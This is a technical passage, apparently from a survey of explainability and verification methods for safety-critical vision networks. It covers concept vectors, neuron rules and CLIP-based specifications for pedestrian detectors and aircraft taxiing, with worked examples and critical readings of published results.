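The gradient $\nabla f_{head}(h)$ shows how fast the output rises with each number in the embedding. Suppose the output is a score for "pedestrian" and the gradient for one image is (0.5, 1, 0.2). The sensitivity is the dot product of this gradient with the "leg" vector (2, 0, −1), which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so a small step towards "leg" raises the score. For another image the gradient is (0.1, 1, 0.6) and the sensitivity is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the same step lowers the score. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity.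 If 80 of 100 pedestrian images have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8.

In the addition example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a probe recovered $i+j$ from a unit that the output multiplied by zero. The gradient with respect to that unit is zero, so the sensitivity correctly shows no dependence. The sensitivity can still mislead when the vector comes from a classifier, such as (1, −1) in the bright-light example. If a head ignores the leg channel and subtracts the light channel, the gradient is (0, −1) and the sensitivity is +1, as if legs raised the score. The difference of means, (1, 0), gives the correct sensitivity, 0.

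The TCAV score also ignores the size of the effect, so 80 sensitivities of 0.001 outweigh 20 of −5. If the head is a single linear layer, as in Hu and colleagues' classifier, the gradient of a class score is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, even for a random vector. An engineer should therefore choose an earlier layer and compare the score with those of vectors learned from random groups of images.

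A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If a detector's confidence in a pedestrian is already very high, a small step along the "leg" direction may hardly change it, even though the detector would miss the person if the legs were hidden. An assessor also cannot tell from the sensitivity or the TCAV score when the system will fail.

### What changes for an object detector

TCAV needs a single number, but a detector produces many candidate boxes, so the engineer must choose a box and one of its class scores or coordinates. To study recognition, the engineer would choose the pedestrian score. If the system uses the lower edge of the box to estimate distance, the position of that edge may matter more. When an image contains several people, the TCAV score should count boxes instead of images, since the detector may depend on legs for one person and not for another.

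The choice is hardest for a missed pedestrian, because no final box exists. The engineer can instead use the discarded candidate box that best overlaps the person. Suppose its pedestrian score was 0.3 and the detector required 0.5. The sensitivity then shows whether a stronger "leg" signal would have raised this score. Discarded candidates also matter when two boxes compete for the same person. A small change in the image can change which box survives, and an explanation of the first may not hold for the second.

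Small objects cause problems in the embedding itself. A layer that shrinks a 400 × 400 pixel image by a factor of 32 has a grid of about 13 by 13 cells. A distant pedestrian may fit into one cell, where no mask can separate the legs from the head. That cell contributes only 1/169, or 0.6%, to an average over the whole grid. Net2Vec avoids this dilution, so it suits detectors better than a classifier of whole images does.

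### Body parts in pedestrian detectors

In a 2021 study, Schwalbe adapted Net2Vec to larger networks and to body parts. The original method filtered out weak activations, which required keeping the activations for the entire data set in memory. Schwalbe dropped this filter after finding that it made no difference. A different training objective, which directly rewards overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, helped with small parts, as did smaller batches and a higher learning rate.

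The study looked for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and in the detector Mask R-CNN. The images came from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked people's joints. Schwalbe turned these marks into masks by drawing lines for arms and legs and dots for feet, hands and eyes. Because the lines and dots don't match the true shapes of body parts, a concept vector that outlined real legs perfectly would still get less than a full score.

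Mask R-CNN represented the body parts much better than the two classifiers, in which hands and feet scored poorly. Later layers mostly did better than early ones, despite their coarser grids. The vectors for related parts were close together, with hand near arm and foot near leg, while the vector for eye was the furthest from the others.

Schwalbe then tested whether the networks represent near and distant people differently, which could mean that a detector works worse at some distances. The study grouped people as far, middle or close by their estimated height in the image. Vectors trained on all sizes performed about as well on each group as expected, given that IoU tends to give lower scores for small objects, so Schwalbe concluded that the representation is mostly independent of size. But even the "far" group included only people at least a fifth of the image height, and MS COCO marks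 no joints on very small people, so the result does not cover the distant pedestrians that a fast car has to detect early.

### Checking that body parts belong to a detected person

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used such vectors to look for missed pedestrians. Their rule is that a body part must belong to a person. If the network's internal layers contain a leg but its output contains no person there, something has probably gone wrong. They tested the rule on Mask R-CNN and a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, without retraining either. These are the layers they used and the IoU of each body part, with the detection threshold tuned:

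| Body part | Mask R-CNN: layer | IoU | EfficientDet D1: layer | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye | 3 | 0.436 | 5 | 0.340 |
| arm | 4 | 0.330 | 6 | 0.305 |
| leg | 3 | 0.326 | 5 | 0.310 |
| ankle | 3 | 0.210 | 4 | 0.142 |
| wrist | 4 | 0.184 | 6 | 0.150 |

The check uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. This preserves the difference between a faint leg and a clear one. In one version, "A or B" has the value $a + b - ab$ and "A implies B" has the value $1 - a + ab$. For each pixel, the method first combines the five body parts with "or". With 0.6 for leg, 0.5 for ankle and 0 for the rest, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The value for "person" is the detector's confidence inside a predicted box and 0 outside. The alarm value is 1 minus the truth of the implication:

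$$1 - (1 - a + ab) = a(1-b)$$

The alarm at that pixel is 0.8 if no box covers it, and 0.8 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.08 if a box with a confidence of 0.9 does. To avoid alarms from single pixels, the method averages these values over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head in the test images, and uses the highest average as the image's score.

Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if people the network missed filled at least half of some window. The chance that a faulty image scored higher than a sound one was 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The check was better at locating the missed pixels, with 0.83 and 0.85 respectively.

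They conclude that one rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors, but the rule was weak at flagging whole images as faulty. They report that 27.7% of the images were faulty, which fits the Mask R-CNN scores. An alarm on every image would then have an F1 score of 2 · 0.277 / 1.277 = 0.43, and the best threshold for Mask R-CNN reached only 0.47. For EfficientDet, they highlight a setting that catches at least 98% of faulty images with a precision of at least 0.60. But that detector's scores imply that roughly 58% of its images were faulty, so an alarm on every image would have a precision of about 0.58. A stricter setting was more useful because at least 95% of its alarms were correct, though it caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. That would be too few for a runtime monitor, but the setting is an easy way to pick images for inspection.

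Fuzzy logic helped most when nobody tuned the threshold. For EfficientDet, the F1 score at the default threshold rose from 0.42 with true-or-false logic to 0.59 with the best fuzzy version. With tuned thresholds, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.76.

In the images with the worst scores, Mask R-CNN tended to draw boxes that were too small around people whose bodies were visually split by an object in front of them. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet tended to miss people whose faces were only slightly hidden. A developer could respond by adding training images of partly hidden people.

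Schwalbe and colleagues also tried to find false boxes with the reverse rule, that a detected person should have a body part. For Mask R-CNN, only 1.6% of the boxes were false, and the best F1 score was 0.25.

Both rules can fail when the detector does, because the concept vectors and the detector use the same encoder. If that encoder barely responds to someone in a dark coat, the check finds no body parts and raises no alarm. The rules also assume a certain anatomy, which Schwalbe and colleagues warn could make safety guarantees unfair. For example, a rule about legs gives less protection to a wheelchair user with a blanket over their knees. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) includes this kind of check in a template for a safety argument.

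### Comparing concepts between networks

A manufacturer that replaces one detector with another needs to know whether findings about the old network still apply. The two networks' concept vectors can't be compared directly, because the networks have different channels and often different numbers of them. In 2023, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues instead computed the cosine similarity between each network's concept vector and each of the same 200 test images, then correlated the two lists. If three images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in one network and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the other, the correlation is 1, because the images have the same order and relative spacing.

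They compared three detectors, YOLOv5, SSD and an R-CNN, on the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso". Layers at the same relative depth were generally the most similar, even though the networks had different numbers of layers. The R-CNN's encoder, MobileNetV3, was an exception, with similar information both near the beginning and in the middle. An engineer who knows where one network represents legs can reasonably start looking at the same relative depth in another.

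The comparison does not show that two detectors will share the same faults. All three detectors were trained on MS COCO, so the study provides little evidence about networks trained on other data. The example images for each concept were cut-outs on random noise, which do not resemble street scenes, and the researchers used YOLOv5's layers to find the cut-outs. Two networks can also rank images similarly for a reason unrelated to legs, such as the size of the person.

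### One vector per image

The methods described so far give each concept a single vector per layer, but a network may represent a nearby car and a distant one differently. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, therefore fit a separate vector to each image. Their method, also known as guided concept projection vectors, starts with the vector's weights at zero and adjusts them until the weighted sum of the activation maps reproduces the concept's mask in that image. The analyst then groups similar vectors into clusters.

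A cluster can show a subgroup within a concept or confusion between concepts. The method measures confusion by purity, the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common concept. A cluster of 60 trucks, 30 cars and 10 buses has a purity of 0.6. When several concepts are mixed, the method splits large clusters until each has a purity above 0.8 or a further split would leave clusters with less than 5% of the samples.

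The study used six networks and 3,212 masks of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, along with other images. The vectors for cars formed near, middle and far groups. In an early encoder layer of DETR, a transformer-based detector, cars, buses and trucks overlapped, as did bicycles and motorcycles. Some of the overlap arose because annotators had labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. Engineers should rule out such labelling errors before attributing the overlap to the network.

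The distance groups are compatible with Schwalbe's finding that body parts look much the same at every size, because one vector can work acceptably at all distances even if each distance has a slightly better one. The two results also come from different networks and concepts. A vector fitted to one image separates the car from that image's background, so the "far" group may partly reflect what usually surrounds distant cars.

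With the recommended starting point, the average IoU in YOLOv5 was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the layer. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.33 for legs in Mask R-CNN, because they are for whole objects and were measured on the same images used to learn the vectors. In one layer, 22% of the fits failed completely.

Transformers need an extra step, because they produce tokens instead of activation maps. Mikriukov and colleagues arrange the tokens in the grid of image patches they came from and treat each entry in a token as a channel. This worked for two transformer classifiers and for DETR's encoder, though they tested it on general photographs rather than driving recordings.

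The method does not extend to DETR's decoder, which produces the boxes, because each of the decoder's "object queries" gathers information from the whole image and has no fixed place on the grid. The clusters can show that the encoder represents some trucks and cars alike, but not whether this affects a particular box. To test that, an engineer could take the gradient of one query's "truck" score along a concept vector from the encoder, as TCAV does for a classifier.

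## Turning neuron activations into rules

A concept vector combines all the neurons of a layer into one score. Feature-guided analysis instead looks for a few neurons whose values are associated with a concept, and expresses the association as an if-then rule. These rules resemble the failure rules that Kim and colleagues learned over scene features, but their conditions refer to neurons inside the network. Engineers can test such a rule on new images, and software can check it quickly while the network runs.

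### Growing a tree and reading off a rule

The engineer first chooses a layer, usually a dense layer near the output, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The network processes a set of images while software records the activation (value) of each neuron in that layer. Someone labels each image by whether it shows the feature, or concept, such as a shadow on the runway. A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations.

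Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, give an example of a rule from such a tree:

$$N_{15} \le 0.68 \;\wedge\; N_{9} \le 0.34 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{feature present}$$

If neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the rule predicts that the feature is present. Six invented images show how a tree could arrive at it:

| Image | Neuron 15 | Neuron 9 | Shadow |
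|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | present |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | present |
| C | 0.40 | 0.38 | absent |
| D | 0.86 | 0.20 | absent |
| E | 1.10 | 0.70 | absent |
| F | 1.40 | 0.05 | absent |

The algorithm tries thresholds on every neuron and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. Here it keeps 0.68 on neuron 15, halfway between the activations for images B and D. None of the images above this threshold has a shadow. Images A, B and C fall below it. A second threshold, 0.34 on neuron 9, separates C from A and B, and the path to A and B is the rule.

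The groups at the ends of the paths are the tree's leaves. Feature-guided analysis keeps only the pure leaves, in which all images have the same label. In Formica and colleagues' example, a leaf with 212 images that all show the feature would yield a rule. A leaf with 66 images that show the feature and 3 that don't is discarded, although a rule based on it would have been right for 96% of those images. For each feature, the analysis then reports the rule whose leaf contains the most images.

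A rule's precision is the share of images matching it that show the feature, and its recall is the share of images showing the feature that match it. Because the leaves are pure, every rule has 100% precision on the images that produced it, so only its precision on separate test images is informative.

Recall is low partly because of the form of the rules. Suppose a network represents a shadow whenever the activations of two neurons sum to more than 1. A concept vector captures this with a single threshold on the sum. A tree can only set a threshold on one neuron at a time, so it must approximate the slanted boundary with many small steps, and its largest leaf covers only some of the shadows.

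### Results on TaxiNet and a road detector

The first experiments used Boeing's TaxiNet and YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object detector trained on street scenes. Formica and colleagues reproduce the results, some of which are:

| Network | Feature | Conditions in rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69.2% |
| | centreline present | 4 | 93.0% | 100% |
| | centreline absent | 2 | 100% | 12.0% |
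| | aircraft on the centreline | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| | no skid marks ("skid: no") | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| | *average of 12 rules* | 3.5 | 76.65% | 61.88% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| | pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| | pedestrian absent | 14 | 77% | 22% |
| | *average of 8 rules* | 18.1 | 74.25% | 32.13% |

The precision of the TaxiNet rules varies widely around the average. The ten rules other than "no skid marks" and "aircraft on the centreline" have an average precision of 90.6%. Formica and colleagues attribute the zero precision for "no skid marks" to a lack of examples. Only five training images satisfied that rule, and the test images probably included very few runways without skid marks.

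The TaxiNet experiment had only 450 labelled images, half for learning the rules and half for testing them, which makes the perfect precision for "centreline absent" less impressive. The percentages for the two centreline rules would fit a test set of 200 images with a centreline and 25 without. If that was the split, the "absent" rule matched only three images, all correctly. A rule that is right half the time would get all three right one time in eight.

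With the same numbers, the "present" rule matched all 200 images with a centreline but also about 15 of the 25 without one. Answering "present" every time would already have a precision of 89%, so the rule's 93% is a modest improvement. An operator might use this rule to keep the system within its operational design domain, since a network that follows a centreline needs to see one. But the rule would let through more than half of the images without a centreline.

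The rules for YOLOv4-Tiny were weaker. The "pedestrian present" rule had a recall of 35% and a precision of 70%. Out of 1,000 images with pedestrians, it would match 350 and miss 650. It would also match about 150 images without pedestrians, or 30% of its 500 matches.

The "pedestrian absent" rule does little to fill this gap. Suppose the test set also has 1,000 images without pedestrians. The rule matches 220 of them and, at 77% precision, wrongly matches about 66 images with pedestrians. If both rules come from the same tree, no image can match both, so together they give an answer for 786 of the 2,000 images, and 216 of those answers are wrong.

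The detector may have recognised the 650 pedestrians that the rule missed. The rule tests only whether certain neurons respond in a certain way when a pedestrian is present, and the detector may use other neurons to recognise people. Position probably contributes to the low recall. The rules came from a layer with 798,720 neurons, arranged in grids like the activation maps in Net2Vec, so each neuron responds to one part of the image. A condition on a neuron for the left side of the street cannot detect someone on the right. Net2Vec avoids this problem by applying the same weights at every position.

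### Repeating the experiments on digits and lymphoma

Formica and colleagues wanted to repeat the study in 2025, but the original code was not public, the TaxiNet data belonged to Boeing, and nobody had released the retrained YOLOv4-Tiny or its training settings. They therefore reimplemented the method and applied it to 70,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and to 442,398 small patches of microscope images showing three types of lymphoma.

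Precision averaged 99.63% for digits and 99.37% for lymphoma, much higher than in the original experiments, while recall was 60.30% and 46.08%. The paper concludes that the results confirm the method's maturity, but the task was easier. The features were the classes the networks had learned to distinguish, such as "digit 1", or combinations of classes, such as "a digit with a circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9. The last layers of a digit classifier should separate the digits cleanly. TaxiNet, by contrast, outputs an offset and an angle, and its training did not require it to represent shadows or skid marks separately.

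The lymphoma patches were easier still. The original labels applied to whole microscope images, parts of which may show no sign of the disease, so Formica and colleagues kept only patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95%. The first network they analysed had the same design as the one used for this filtering. The rules therefore only had to recover distinctions that a network of this design already made with high scores.

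In the replication, switching to another digit classifier raised average recall from 60% to 82%. Across versions of one lymphoma network trained on different parts of the data, average recall ranged from 67% to 90%, while precision varied by only about 2 percentage points. A manufacturer should therefore learn and test the rules again each time it retrains a network. Low recall in one network is also only weak evidence that the network does not represent the concept, since a similar network may allow a much better rule.

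Visual similarity was a poor guide to which digits could share a rule. The rule for "1 or 6" found 94% of its digits in the test images, while the rule for "6 or 9" found 88%, although 6 and 9 look more alike to people. An engineer who groups road users by appearance could likewise end up with weaker rules.

### Joining several rules

A simple way to increase recall is to use more than one leaf. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga et al., 2026) joins several rules for the same feature with "or", so an image only has to match one of them. Each image falls in exactly one leaf of a tree, so no image counts twice and the rules' recalls add up.

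In one example, 4,000 images show the feature. One rule matches 2,900 of them and 31 images without the feature, and another matches the remaining 1,100 and 221 without it. The rules have recalls of 72.5% and 27.5%, which add up to a combined recall of 100%. Their precisions of 98.9% and 83.3% do not add up this way. The combined precision is 94.1%, since 4,000 of the 4,252 matched images show the feature.

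On the digits, combining the ten best rules raised average recall from 59.55% to 85.31% and lowered precision from 99.72% to 98.83%. The first lymphoma network gave a similar result. However, combined rules are long. On the digits, an average single rule had about 20 conditions, ten rules together had nearly 200, and reaching 95% recall on the training images took about 780. At that length the combined rule is still useful for labelling images automatically, but an assessor could hardly review it by hand.

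Formica and colleagues did not test the ensembles on driving or taxiing images. For YOLOv4-Tiny, even the best "pedestrian present" rule was wrong in 30% of its matches. The additional rules would come from smaller leaves with less supporting evidence, so precision could fall further than it did for digits.

### Rules about correct and incorrect outputs

Feature-guided analysis grew out of a tool called Prophecy. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes its current version. The tool uses the same kind of tree but can also predict a property of the network's output, such as "the network answers 5" or "the answer is correct". The tree's conditions either compare activations with learned thresholds, as above, or only check whether neurons are on (above zero) or off.

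A solver can sometimes prove a rule about the output, because the output consists of numbers. Gopinath and colleagues used Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, on a small digit classifier. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule came from the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, so it almost restated the output. A rule for the digit 2, taken from the layer before, was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that images that satisfied the rule could not be classified as any of six other digits, but it ran out of time on the remaining three.

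Even a complete proof covers fewer inputs than the rule does, because the solver checks only inputs and activations within the range spanned by the training images that match the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the range and tries again, if necessary until only a single image is left. A feature rule such as "shadow present" cannot be proved this way, because a shadow, like a pedestrian, has no exact definition in pixels, so evidence for such rules has to come from labelled images.

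Gopinath and colleagues also looked for rules that predict when CLIP, a vision-language model, confuses cars and trucks. They used 400 correctly classified images and 97 misclassified ones, with 263,168 activations for each image. The test results do not support their view that the resulting rules have potential. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 67.0%, but the reported percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images, or 67.1%, correctly. The rule for errors matched 11 test images, of which 4 (36%) were errors, compared with 33% of the whole test set. With so many more neurons than images, a decision tree can easily find neurons that separate the training images by chance.

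### Rejecting images while the aircraft taxis

Rules about activations can serve as a runtime monitor, like the rules for drone images. Prophecy can label a network's output on each new image as correct, incorrect or uncertain. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares it with two other methods of judging reliability, DeepInfer and SelfChecker, and reports that only Prophecy could handle both images and tables without modification.

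For a taxiing aircraft, the important question is whether such a monitor makes the whole system safer. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, using a mathematical model of TaxiNet, the steering and the aircraft. They divided positions into five classes and headings into three, counted how often TaxiNet confused one class with another on 11,108 images, and used these frequencies as the probabilities in the model. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct 67.5% of the time, wrong towards one side 30.4% and wrong towards the other 2.1%.

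The monitor used rules for invalid behaviour, meaning an error of more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues learned these rules from 5,554 images and the 160 neurons in TaxiNet's three dense layers, so they had far more images per neuron than the CLIP experiment. One rule had eight conditions, and TaxiNet's estimate was invalid on all 755 images that matched it. Applied to the 11,108 images, the selected rules discarded 1,983, or 17.9%. TaxiNet did somewhat better on the rest:

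| | All 11,108 images | 9,125 images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Position class correct | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading class correct | 69.99% | 76% |

The improvement is limited. The mean heading error on accepted images is still above 5 degrees, which counts as invalid. The monitor discarded 1,143 of the 3,333 images with the wrong heading class, or about a third. It also discarded 840 images with the right heading class, though some of these may have had a large position error. When the aircraft was slightly to the right of the centreline, the monitor reduced the share of correct position estimates from 65.8% to 62.8%.

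Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in such a model, to calculate the monitor's effect on safety. Leaving the taxiway (defined as being more than 8 metres from the centreline) and turning by more than 35 degrees were both less likely with the monitor. When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. The calculated probability of aborting was very small.

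That last result depends on the model's doubtful assumption that every new image has the same 17.9% chance of rejection, whatever happened to the one before. If the system may take ten images, the chance that the monitor rejects them all is then 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images from a taxiing aircraft show almost the same scene, so if a shadow led to one rejection, the next nine images will probably contain it too. The aircraft would then abort far more often than the model predicts. The model also leaves out the possibility that TaxiNet's errors persist in the same way and repeatedly push the aircraft to one side. Recordings of real taxi runs, with the images in their original order, would show how much this matters.

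The monitor's rules also contain no concepts. When they reject an image, an operator learns that TaxiNet's estimate is probably wrong, but has to find out separately whether a shadow, a skid mark or something else was responsible.

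## Reading a network through a vision-language model

Concept vectors and neuron rules both depend on labelled images, and each new concept needs a new set. A vision-language model avoids most of the work of collecting them because its training has already connected images with words. CLIP, the model that most of this research uses, has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. Its developers trained both encoders on a very large collection of captioned images, so that each image's embedding would point in nearly the same direction as its caption's. Mangal and colleagues use CLIP to examine a separate network that learned from images alone. They map this network's embeddings into CLIP's space and compare them there with the embeddings of words.

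### Concept vectors from captions

CLIP usually labels an image by choosing the class whose caption, such as "An image of a truck", lies closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on those particular classes. Mangal and colleagues do the same with concepts.

A concept has many possible captions, each with a slightly different embedding. They therefore insert the concept's name into about 70 templates, such as "a photo of a … object" and "a blurry photo of a …", and average the embeddings. With $g_{txt}$ for the text encoder and $t_1$ to $t_k$ for the captions, the concept vector is

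$$c = \frac{g_{txt}(t_1) + \dots + g_{txt}(t_k)}{k}$$

Suppose CLIP's space had only two dimensions, and two captions for "metallic" had the embeddings (5, 1) and (3, 5). The concept vector for "metallic" would be their mean, (4, 3). Two captions for "ears" with embeddings (1, 5) and (−1, 5) would give a concept vector of (0, 5).

This requires no labelled images, but the captions need some care. Several templates describe doodles, cartoons and paintings, which vehicle cameras don't record, and others become ungrammatical when filled with an adjective ("a photo of many metallic"). According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), each of CLIP's encoders learns which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing an image with a caption does not reliably use this information. A photograph of a red car beside a white van might match "a white car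 and a red van" about as well as the correct caption. Similarly, any dark object near a person could raise the score for "pedestrian in dark clothing".

### An affine map between two networks

The perception network and CLIP have different embeddings for the same image. If $w$ is the perception network's embedding, an affine map converts it into an embedding $z$ in CLIP's space:

$$z = Mw + d$$

Here $M$ is a matrix and $d$ a vector. Engineers fit both by least squares, which means minimising the average squared distance between $z$ and CLIP's own embedding of the same image. With $g_{img}$ for CLIP's image encoder and $N$ training images, they minimise

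$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big| M f_{enc}(x) + d - g_{img}(x) \big|^2$$

CLIP supplies the target for each image, so this step needs no labels either.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They kept the map affine because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the embedding. A deep network, for example, might itself learn to recognise wheels from details that the perception network never combined into that concept. An affine map can only form weighted sums of the perception network's existing values and add a constant, like the linear classifier in TCAV.

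Moayeri and colleagues judged each map partly by its R², the share of the variation in the target embeddings that it predicts. Maps into CLIP worked well for a range of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Maps from a smaller space into a larger one did worse because they have fewer numbers to predict from. Moayeri and colleagues also used mapped embeddings to detect attributes in RIVAL10, a subset of ImageNet annotated with 18 attributes such as "wheels" and "hairy". An image with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

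### Comparing two concepts

A strength predicate states that one concept is more strongly present than another in the network's representation of an image. For concept vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$, the predicate $c_1 > c_2$ is true if

$$\cos(z, c_1) > \cos(z, c_2)$$

Suppose the perception network's embedding of an image of a truck is $w$ = (3, 1), and the map is $z_1 = w_1 + 1$ and $z_2 = 3w_2 - 3$. (In a real map, every entry of $z$ depends on all the entries of $w$.) The image's embedding in CLIP's space is then $z$ = (4, 0), which has length 4. Its similarity to "metallic" is (4·4 + 0·3) / (4·5) = 0.8, and its similarity to "ears" is (4·0 + 0·5) / (4·5) = 0, so the predicate "metallic > ears" is true for this image.

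Comparing two concepts avoids having to choose a similarity threshold above which a concept counts as present, but the comparison can be biased towards one of the two. Image and text embeddings occupy separate parts of CLIP's space, which is known as the modality gap. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this gap by subtracting the average embedding from images and concepts. Mangal and colleagues' definition does not include this step.

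In the two-dimensional example, the correction could reverse a result. Suppose the average image has the embedding (1, 4) and a truck has (2, 5). The truck's similarity is 0.85 to "metallic" and 0.93 to "ears", so the predicate is false. Subtracting the average from the truck's embedding leaves (1, 1), and if the concept vectors stay the same, the similarities become 0.99 and 0.71. The predicate is now true, but its meaning has shifted slightly, because it now compares how far the truck differs from the average image in the direction of each concept.

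### Writing requirements in Con_spec

Mangal and colleagues built a small specification language, Con_spec, around the strength predicate. It has only one other basic statement, predict($x$, $c$), which is true if the network assigns image $x$ to class $c$. Users combine the two with "not", "and" and "or". For a classifier of animals and vehicles, they could write

$$predict(x, truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$$

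If the network outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must score higher than the concept "ears". Mangal and colleagues regard such a property as a formal explanation because it requires the network to predict "truck" for what they call the right reasons.

Users can also reason from concepts to classes. The language defines hasCon($x$, metallic) to mean that "metallic" is stronger in image $x$ than every other concept on a list, which usually contains only concepts that should be absent. A specification can then require the network to output "truck" or "car" for an image with "metallic" and "wheels" but without "ears".

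Whether a specification is true depends on the set of images it covers and on how software measures the strength of a concept. A different vision-language model, or different captions, could make the same specification false for the same network. This may matter little for "wheels outweigh ears", but a safety requirement that refers to "runway edge" would have the same dependence.

### Why the check becomes a linear program

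Testing a property on a few thousand images does not guarantee that it holds for others. Mangal and colleagues instead try to prove it for a whole region of the embedding space, which contains infinitely many points.

The proof needs to check only the head and the map, so it can leave out the encoder, which is by far the largest part of the network. Both halves of the property depend on the image only through the embedding $w$, because the head calculates the class from $w$ and the map calculates $z$ from $w$. If the property is true for every embedding in a region, it is therefore true for every image whose embedding falls in that region.

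Cosine similarity divides by the length of $z$, which would make the problem non-linear. Fortunately, the length appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels:

$$\frac{z \cdot c_1}{|z|\,|c_1|} > \frac{z \cdot c_2}{|z|\,|c_2|} \iff z \cdot \left( \frac{c_1}{|c_1|} - \frac{c_2}{|c_2|} \right) > 0$$

The lengths of the concept vectors remain, but these are fixed numbers. Since $z$ is an affine function of $w$, the whole condition is linear in $w$. If the head is a single linear layer with weights $A$ and offsets $b$, the condition for the output "truck" is linear too. A solver then has to

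$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon = z \cdot \left( \frac{c_2}{|c_2|} - \frac{c_1}{|c_1|} \right)$$

subject to three sets of constraints:

- $l_i \le w_i \le u_i$ for every entry of $w$, which keeps the embedding in the region;
- $(A_{truck} - A_k) \cdot w + b_{truck} - b_k \ge 0$ for every other class $k$, which keeps the output at "truck";
- $z = Mw + d$.

This is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with hundreds of variables. The solver searches for the worst violation, an embedding that the head labels "truck" but in which ears outweigh wheels by the largest possible margin $\varepsilon$. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is below zero, the region contains no counterexample, so the property holds there.

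The example with "metallic" and "ears" is small enough to solve by hand. Dividing the two concept vectors by their lengths gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The predicate requires $0.8z_1 - 0.4z_2 > 0$, and substituting the map turns this into

$$0.8w_1 - 1.2w_2 + 2 > 0$$

In this example, the head compares two scores, $w_1$ for "truck" and $w_2$ for "cat", and outputs "truck" when $w_1 \ge w_2$. Among the points labeled "truck" in the region where $w_1$ runs from 1 to 5 and $w_2$ from 0 to 4, the left side is smallest at (4, 4), where it equals 3.2 − 4.8 + 2 = 0.4. Because this minimum is above zero, "metallic" outweighs "ears" for every embedding in the region that the head labels "truck". The property fails in a larger region where $w_1$ can reach 7 and $w_2$ can reach 6, because the left side at (6, 6) is 4.8 − 7.2 + 2 = −0.4.

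Most perception networks have heads with several layers and non-linear functions between them. The proof would still not need to include the encoder, but engineers would need a more powerful solver, such as the Marabou program that Gopinath and colleagues used on digits.

### The study on RIVAL10

Mangal and colleagues tried the method on ResNet18, an image classifier that Hu and colleagues later examined with the same kind of map. Mangal's team used RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, including truck, car, plane, ship, cat and frog. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly, and CLIP's zero-shot classifier 98.79%. Each network's embeddings contain 512 numbers. The map between them had an R² of 0.786 on the test images, so it left about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's embeddings unexplained.

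The concepts were the 18 annotated attributes. Mangal and colleagues considered an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images for that class showed it. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 6 · 12 = 72 predicates of the form "relevant > irrelevant". Frogs had one relevant attribute, "wet", which gives 17 predicates. The ten classes had 522 predicates in total.

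The first experiment measured how often each predicate was true on test images of its class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high both for CLIP alone and for ResNet18 through the map, except for predicates involving "text". The 70% threshold may be one reason, because "text" would count as relevant to trucks even if almost a third of them had no visible writing.

Only predicates that were true for more than 95% of the training images went on to the formal check, which took at most a few seconds per property. Mangal and colleagues bounded the regions in three ways, always by recording the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers over a group of images:

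| Images that set the bounds | Regions for "truck" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all images ResNet18 labels "truck" | 1 | largest violations |
| only those it labels "truck" correctly | 1 | smaller violations for every property |
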